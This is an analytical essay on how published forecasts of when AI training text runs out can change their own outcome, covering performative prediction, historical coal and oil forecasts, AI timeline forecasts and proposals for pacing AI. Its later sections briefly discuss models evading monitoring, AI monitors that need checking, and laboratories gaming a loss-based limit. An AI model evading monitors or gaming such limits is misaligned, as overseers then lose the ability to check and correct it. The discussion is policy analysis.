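If the forecaster publishes 4.2 years, laboratories halve their growth and exhaustion takes 8.4 years. If the forecaster publishes 8.4 years, laboratories slow their growth less and exhaustion comes after 5.0. Only a forecast of about 6.5 years comes true. When the forecast, p, is between 5 and 10 years, exhaustion comes after 42/p years, and p = 42/p gives p = √42, or 6.48. The forecaster would therefore have to forecast exhaustion in mid-2030, although text would run out in 2028 if nobody published a forecast.

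The correct forecast depends on how strongly laboratories react, as Palacio-Vera's objection implies. If they made only half the cuts assumed here, the correct forecast would be 5.4 years. If they ignored the forecast, it would be 4.2 years. The model also leaves out further growth in the stock while laboratories hold back. If the stock keeps growing by 7 percent a year, halving the growth of text use delays exhaustion to about 9.2 years instead of 8.4.

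Publication can also bring the date forward. If a forecast of scarcity convinces publishers that their text is valuable, and they withdraw a quarter of the stock from AI developers, the time to exhaustion falls by −log₁₀(0.75)/0.38, or a third of a year, from 4.2 years to 3.9. Laboratories could shorten it further by hurrying to train on text before its owners close access. If their text use grew a quarter faster, that alone would cut the time from 4.2 years to 3.4. If publishers withdraw a quarter of the stock and laboratories also cut their growth as in the table, the correct public forecast is about 6.2 years.

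In this model, a forecast of 4.2 years is correct if text use keeps growing at its old rate, which is the case Epoch AI asked about. Villalobos and colleagues cite Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 percent chance that scaling would stall for lack of data. That estimate seems to be for a different case, since it presumably allowed for whatever he expected laboratories to do about the shortage.

### Finding the number by trial and error

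A forecaster who doesn't know R might publish a forecast, see what happens and revise it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this process for machine-learning models that make predictions about people. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When such a model's predictions stop matching events, its developers usually retrain it on newer data, which reflect people's reactions to the old model. The process settles if it reaches a model that retraining would leave unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and it is a fixed point of the same general kind as the one from 1954.

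Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

In the invented model of exhaustion dates, the forecasts never settle. The forecaster publishes 4.2 and sees 8.4, publishes 8.4 and sees 5.0, then publishes 5.0 and sees 8.4 again. Near the correct forecast, publishing a date one month later makes exhaustion come about a month earlier, which is slightly too strong a reaction for the revisions to converge. If laboratories made only half the cuts, the successive forecasts would be 4.2, 5.6 and 5.4, and would then hardly change.

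Smaller revisions also help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a version of retraining that prevents large changes from one model to the next. In the exhaustion model, a forecaster could revise each forecast only halfway toward the outcome it produced. The forecasts would then be 4.2, 6.3 and 6.48, and the last is correct. But text would run out at most once, so a real forecaster could never compare several published dates with their outcomes, and would have to rely on changes in the growth of training sets.

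In some cases, no single published number can be correct. Suppose that laboratories halve the growth of their data use if the forecast is below six years and otherwise change nothing. The data then lasts 8.4 years if the forecast is below six and 4.2 years if it is not. Such abrupt responses are plausible in AI because a few companies do most of the largest training runs, and each run is a single decision.

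Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can get around this by choosing the forecast partly at random, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Here the forecaster would publish a number just below six with a probability of 43 percent and exactly six otherwise. The average outcome would be six years, the same as the average forecast, but each forecast would be about two years too high or too low. Perdomo makes the same criticism of the old standard of correctness, since forecasts can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The averages would also mean little for an event that happens only once.

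Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't necessarily lead them to the fixed point either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point added to the forecast. The fixed point is 75 percent, because a forecast of 75 percent makes the chance 75 percent. But a forecast of 83 percent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, even though the true chance is then only 77 percent. The forum discussion *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that forecasters can improve their scores both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

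### Self-defeat and ordinary substitution

A forecast of scarcity can fail even if nobody reads it, because as a material gets scarcer, its price usually rises, and buyers respond by using less of it or switching to something else.

Separating the two cases requires asking what would have happened without publication. The philosopher Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, uses this test to define strongly reflexive predictions, which publication turns from true to false or the reverse. He thinks few predictions in the social sciences are so clear-cut, and adds a class of weakly reflexive ones, where publication only changes the probability of the event. An exhaustion forecast could be weakly self-defeating if publishing it delayed exhaustion by a few months, even if most of the total delay had other causes.

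Economists have measured how much prices alone can spur innovation. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. The quality of the existing knowledge available to inventors also had a strong effect. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, associated a quarter to a half of the efficiency gains in new models of home appliances over two decades with rising energy prices since 1973. A sizeable part of the gains seemed to come from technical progress that would have happened anyway.

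Efficiency also responded more strongly to prices after the government required energy labels on the appliances. The labels gave buyers information without making energy scarcer. A published exhaustion date might similarly make laboratories respond faster to a shortage they could already feel. Prices and forecasts are also hard to separate completely, because traders who believe a material will run out bid up its price today.

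### Coal and oil

Forecasts about coal and oil are old enough to compare with what happened. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that British coal use was growing by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, Britain would need about 2.6 billion tons in 1961, and by 1970 it would have used more coal than geologists thought lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Like Epoch AI, Jevons compared fast-growing demand with a nearly fixed stock. He expected Britain's growth to stop because deeper mining would make coal too expensive, not because the mines would be empty.

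Jevons was right that the growth in British coal output could not last. Output peaked in 1913 at about 287 million tons, a ninth of his figure for 1961. He was also right that industrial leadership would pass to countries with cheaper resources, above all the United States. His main error was to think that nothing could replace coal. He dismissed petroleum because he thought its supply was more limited and uncertain.

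Jevons's warning about coal had more documented influence on people in power than the forecasts of when training text would run out. William Gladstone, then Britain's finance minister, cited the danger to coal in 1866 as a reason to pay down the national debt, and the government set up a royal commission on coal supplies. But coal output nearly tripled between Jevons's book and the peak. Coal use fell decades later, mainly because oil and gas were cheaper or more convenient, so the forecast failed because other fuels replaced coal, not because people acted on the warning.

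The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1965 if the country's total recoverable oil was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil would delay the peak by only five years, just as more text delays exhaustion only briefly. American production did peak in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades, but Hubbert's forecast that world production would peak around 2000 was wrong. By then the world was producing more than twice as much oil as he had expected at the peak, and production kept rising.

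The American decline ended when drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 record. The new methods made usable oil that Hubbert had not counted, much as careful filtering of web pages enlarged Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of good text. Engineers had been working on the techniques for decades, and high oil prices in the 2000s made shale drilling profitable. Hubbert's forecast helped start a long public argument about oil, but it is hard to see how it could have caused the recovery. American producers also did not pump less before 1970 to avoid the peak he predicted.

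### Which responses to the text shortage were reflexive?

The same test applies to each of the laboratories' responses: would they have done it if nobody had published an exhaustion date?

| Response | Evidence | Likely role of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more text and books | OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so in 2021 | none at the start |
| Reinforcement learning | Amodei considered it in 2020, and it gave large gains for little compute | small at most |
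| Images, audio and video | companies wanted products that could see and talk | small at most |
| Synthetic data | Arcee used it with most public text still unused | unclear, probably small |
| Repeated passes over text | researchers cited the forecast when they tested the method | possibly some |
| Websites blocking crawlers | resentment, server load and lost visitors | no documented role |

In 1961 the economist John Muth argued that firms already use the available information well, so a public prediction will have no substantial effect unless it rests on inside information (quoted in Hoover and Young, *Rational Expectations*, 2013). Epoch AI based its forecast on published scaling research and public counts of web pages, and the laboratories knew more than Epoch AI did about their own training data. Muth's argument applies less well to publishers, investors and officials, who didn't know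 how much text a model needs and could learn it from the forecast.

The growth of training sets after the first forecast is also evidence that laboratories didn't react strongly to it. In the invented model, publishing a near date makes laboratories slow the growth of their training sets. Epoch AI published a date less than two years away in November 2022, and its estimate of growth then rose from 0.22 to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The two estimates draw on different sets of models, and the success of ChatGPT could have hidden a modest slowdown, but laboratories clearly didn't halve the growth of their training sets.

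The research on repeated passes over the same training data is the closest thing to a documented loop, in which a forecast seems to have encouraged research that later changed the forecast. Muennighoff and colleagues cited Epoch AI's first date when they tested repetition, and Epoch AI used their result when it moved the date to 2028. That result multiplied the estimated stock of data by two to five, which accounts for roughly 0.8 to 1.8 years of the delay.

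Still, somebody would probably have tested repeating training data soon without the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues mention a second team, Xue and colleagues, that studied repetition in the same year as a remedy for scarce data, and GPT-3 had already trained on Wikipedia more than three times. The finding also corrected an estimate of the data stock that had been too low from the start, so the forecast was wrong when it was published, rather than made wrong by people's response to it.

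The shift to reinforcement learning looks most like the replacement of coal by oil, since laboratories moved to a cheaper way of improving their models before text ran out. Web text has no price that rises smoothly as the stock shrinks, so falling returns from pretraining largely took the place of rising prices in prompting the shift. Villalobos and colleagues expected scarcity itself to cause this kind of response, which could happen even if nobody had published a date for when text would run out.

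Even a small contribution from the forecasts could delay exhaustion by months. If the growth of text use halved for all reasons combined, exhaustion would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. If publication caused a tenth of that cut, growth would have fallen by 45 percent without it, and exhaustion would have taken 7.6 years. The forecast would then account for about nine months of the delay, more than most estimates of the delay from rewriting good web pages.

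If laboratories train on less text because they expect a shortage, the exhaustion date moves later, but pretraining may also improve more slowly, as the forecasters warned it would once text ran out. An observer might then take the slowdown as proof that text had run out when it had not. OpenAI's flat years could be misread this way, although failed runs and a shift to smaller models explain them better than caution about text does.

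Reactions to a forecast also change what people can learn from its success or failure. In Kopec's example of an election with three voters, an analyst thinks a certain voter favors candidate X, so she predicts that X will win. The other two voters toss coins. If she keeps the prediction to herself, X is three times as likely to win if she is right about that voter as if she is wrong. If she announces it and this persuades one of the others to vote for X, the ratio falls to two. Other reactions can raise the ratio to four or lower it below one. When it is below one, a correct prediction is evidence against her theory.

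Suppose text has an 80 percent chance of running out by 2032 if Epoch AI's model is sound and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Text lasting past 2032 would then be 3.5 times as likely if the model is unsound (70 percent against 20 percent). But if publishing the forecast had halved both chances of running out, the ratio would be only 1.4, and the missed date would be weak evidence against the model. Since the forecasts probably had a small effect on the laboratories, the ratio would be much closer to 3.5.

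## What this means for forecasting AI capabilities

People mostly want an exhaustion date because it might help them predict how capable AI will be in a few years. Two months after moving its date to 2028, Epoch AI used its data estimates for that purpose in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* It examined four possible obstacles to training compute continuing to grow fourfold a year: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the calculations. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, according to The Decoder, which reported that power and chips looked like the biggest obstacles.

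With text alone, however, data would have been a serious obstacle. A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, while an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens growing by 7 percent a year would reach only 450 trillion by 2030. The conclusion relied on also counting images, audio and video. In the experiments of 2026, other media replaced very little text, so the conclusion now has weaker support.

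Running out of data was then no longer among the main worries. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from these trends are changes in regulation or investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

### Timelines without a text limit

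The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. In its November 2026 update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They used six methods:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
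| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI research that speeds itself up | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to fit the speed-up observed in November | February 2027 |

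None of these methods, as the update describes them, has a term for the supply of text. Earlier updates were similar. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought forward their date for a fully automated programmer by about a year and a half because of faster progress in coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to estimate how much more computing and how much better software such a programmer would require, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. When the group allowed for slower growth in an input, it named training compute and human labor.

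A forecast of AI capabilities can reasonably leave out the supply of training text if other training methods keep making up for any shortage. A trend in capabilities already includes the effects of past shortages and developers' responses to them, so a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that developers will handle future shortages about as well. However, a text shortage could affect such a forecast only after the shortage had slowed measured progress.

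The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* still forecasts a limit on training data. It argues that natural text will run out at about the time that growth in training compute slows to a third or a quarter of its present rate, between 2027 and 2029. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release might then take another 20 to 25 years. This assumes that reinforcement learning fails to create sufficiently general new abilities and that the compute of about 2030 is not enough by itself. Such a slowdown would be harder to avoid than one caused by a shortage of text alone, because several limits would apply at once.

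### Why forecasters expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

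| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

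Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's forecast of AI revenue may turn out too high.

It is plausible that people expected too little of AI because they thought it would run out of text. Many of these forecasts date from 2025, shortly after Sutskever's "peak data" talk and the reports that OpenAI's next model had disappointed. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where laboratories could use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program checks. A forecaster who expected a shortage of text and overlooked reinforcement learning would have underestimated progress in those fields.

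But someone who had never thought about the supply of text could have made the same mistake. Todd underestimated progress without expecting a data wall. In March 2025 he had argued that pretraining would keep working through 2028. He gives other reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic trend, going from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

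In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. If the result holds up, the forecast was about 28 years too late. A single expected bottleneck could have contributed to an error that large, but it doesn't seem enough to explain it.

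The published scores cannot show how much of the error came from beliefs about text, because they seldom include forecasters' reasons. A better test would be to ask some forecasters for a date assuming that text runs out in 2028, and others for a date assuming that it never does. If the two groups gave nearly the same dates, beliefs about text could not explain much of the error.

### What would have improved the exhaustion forecasts

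Epoch AI stated that its 2028 date assumed training sets would keep growing at their old rate, but many readers missed this condition, and newspapers reported 2028 as the year the text would run out. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

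A conditional forecast would be more useful if it gave the probability of its condition next to the date. If Epoch AI had thought there was a 40 percent chance that training sets would keep growing at the old rate, its 80 percent chance of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032 would have contributed 32 percentage points (0.4 × 0.8) to an overall probability. The chance that text would run out even if growth slowed would have added something more. Newspapers could have quoted that overall probability without misleading readers. The 20 percent guess by Epoch AI's staff in 2022 was closer to such a figure, but it got much less attention than the dates.

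Forecasters should also predict inputs and outcomes separately, because text, compute, pretraining loss and capability are only loosely connected. Loss was a poor guide to capability during OpenAI's flat years, and compute can be just as poor a guide. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would reach about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. Yet most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 3 percent of that, and in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curve in a rare move"). Forecasters who relied on compute alone would have expected much weaker models.

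Predicting a model's capabilities from its loss is the last step in a forecast and may be the hardest. When OpenAI published its curve, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, in a comment quoted by the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

A forecast of scarcity should include possible substitutes and the time needed to develop them. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues named three substitutes and expected them to work, but left them out of the calculation. The most important substitute so far, reinforcement learning, was not among the three. Even rough probabilities would have been informative. If each of three substitutes has an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. If all three depend on the same thing, such as cheap compute, and succeed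 or fail together, the chance stays at 40 percent. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks may stem from different views of how independent the substitutes are.

AI laboratories can respond quickly with new investment. Anthropic's book scanning took a year, and o3 came seven months after o1. The 2024 forecast put exhaustion four years away, which left time for several such responses.

A forecast also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. The exhaustion forecasts had no usable rule, because the effective stock depends on how the text is filtered and the largest laboratories do not disclose how much text they use. Forecasters could instead have asked whether an outside evaluator with access to a laboratory's records would report, by the end of 2028, that a model had trained on more than 100 trillion distinct tokens of human text. The question would be void if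 no evaluator had access, so that secrecy would not be mistaken for a failed prediction.

Even concrete predictions leave the grader some choices. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on its quantitative predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered that a worse measure. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75 percent.

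Forecasters and laboratories should keep dated records of what they know and expect. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its model's forecasts. METR's later estimates implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues reported that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November, and they looked for the reasons their model had been wrong. Nobody can check what the laboratories believed about training text in 2022 in the same way. If each had deposited a sealed, dated estimate of its own data needs with a third party, it would be much easier to tell whether the forecasts of data exhaustion changed any plans.

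### Bottlenecks that may hold

Forecasters would also be wrong to conclude from the history of text that every bottleneck will be overcome. Some have already expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a great increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025. He had considered it possible that by August AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. Instead, the length of task AI could handle was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but without the large jumps he had thought possible.

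Text was replaceable for fairly specific reasons. Training does not use it up, better filters could find more of it on the web, and laboratories could use compute to rewrite it or to train models on practice tasks instead.

| Resource | Does use deplete it? | How can developers get more? | What can partly replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | no | filter better, repeat, rewrite, license | practice tasks |
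| Electric power | yes | build plants, lines and data centers | more efficient chips and training |
| AI chips | a chip does one job at a time | build factories | more efficient training |
| Human oversight | yes, people's time is limited | train and hire people | AI monitors, if people can trust them |

Power and chips lack most of the features that made text easy to replace. Two laboratories can train on the same text at once, but each needs its own chips. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts if trends continue. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* estimated the capacity of all AI data centers in the United States at about 5 gigawatts. Training, experiments and serving customers each took about a third of AI's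 power, and developers can spread customers' requests across many sites. But building a power plant or chip factory takes years, while a laboratory can rewrite its data in weeks.

The largest training run also cannot grow faster than the supply of computing power for long, because laboratories need chips for customers and experiments. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year, its share of the available computing power would rise 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about five years.

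Better training methods are the main substitute for chips and power. Magic claims to have matched a rival's loss with a fiftieth of the compute, and Anthropic has trained frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that better methods can replace a lot of compute. Forecasters should therefore expect limits on chips and power to slow progress less than a simple extrapolation implies, but should not assume that efficiency will always improve fast enough to make up for those limits.

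A shortage of human oversight, unlike a shortage of text or chips, slows AI development only if developers or governments decide that it must. When text or chips run short, models improve more slowly and the laboratory notices. If people can no longer check what AI systems are doing, training can continue as before, and the first sign of the shortage may be accidents. Laboratories therefore have less incentive to find a substitute for human oversight, and the obvious one, using AI to monitor AI, works only if somebody can check the monitors.

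### Forecasts published to change the outcome

In 2026 leading figures in the industry began to argue for deliberately slowing AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and called for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

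Epoch AI published its exhaustion dates to describe a trend, whereas Amodei published his warning so that people would act to prevent the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people's choices change the size of the risk, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles in Amodei's essay include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

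Pachocki made the most measurable proposal when he published OpenAI's loss curve in November. Under it, developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. OpenAI's Altman said he hoped the field would agree to such limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure for them.

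A limit on how low a model's loss may go would create an artificial bottleneck in pretraining. The history of training text suggests that laboratories might respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, whose gains loss does not measure. A limit just below the loss of OpenAI's o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Caputo saw a similar weakness in the AI laws under discussion in early 2025, which assumed that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable models.

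This substitution might also make AI less safe. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a loss limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI, and Anthropic responds"). Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

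Laboratories could also manipulate the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, and loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so its loss on text containing a Z would be infinite even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

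Larsen and colleagues also worry that laboratories would keep improving their methods under the limit, and could use those improvements to catch up very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it. They still favor the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives more time and a first standard can be amended. Their objections concern how strong the limit would be, and a weak limit can still slow progress. To predict its effect, a forecaster would have to estimate how much progress laboratories would shift elsewhere, an estimate that forecasters of text exhaustion left out.

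### How to score a warning that people heed

If developers slow down and no disaster follows, the warning may have been right, or there may never have been much danger. A forecaster can prepare for this by giving one probability for the case in which people act, another for the case in which they don't, and a third for whether they will act. Suppose that an alarmed forecaster and a skeptic both think there is an even chance that laboratories will adopt limits:

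| Forecaster | Chance of a serious accident without limits | Chance with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 60% | 10% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 10% |

If the laboratories adopt limits and no accident happens, both forecasters get the same score, because they disagreed only about what would happen without limits, which nobody will observe. A single heeded warning therefore gives almost no evidence about which of them was right, however carefully they wrote down their numbers.

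The two forecasters would need to disagree about something that people can observe whether or not the laboratories slow down. For instance, they could predict how often models with a given loss will evade monitoring in tests, then check their predictions against Kaplan's measurements. Developers who refuse the limits would provide some evidence about development without them, though these developers may differ from those who accept. If the limits end and the catch-up that Larsen and colleagues fear follows, its speed would show roughly how far development would have gone without the limits.

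A forecast's condition also needs a definition. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If one company paused training for three months while the others carried on, readers could disagree about whether the assumption had failed. A rule such as "the three leading developers cut their research computing by half for at least six months" would settle most cases if everyone agreed on it before the year began.

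A forecaster who wants people to act on a warning also has a reason to exaggerate its numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* aimed for accuracy rather than exhortation, though they also hoped to start a conversation about steering towards better outcomes. The grades they later published are a good check on that aim, because they covered predictions about 2025 that came true or failed before governments or companies had done much to slow AI down. Early, checkable predictions like these give readers some basis for judging a forecaster's later warnings, including any that people heed.
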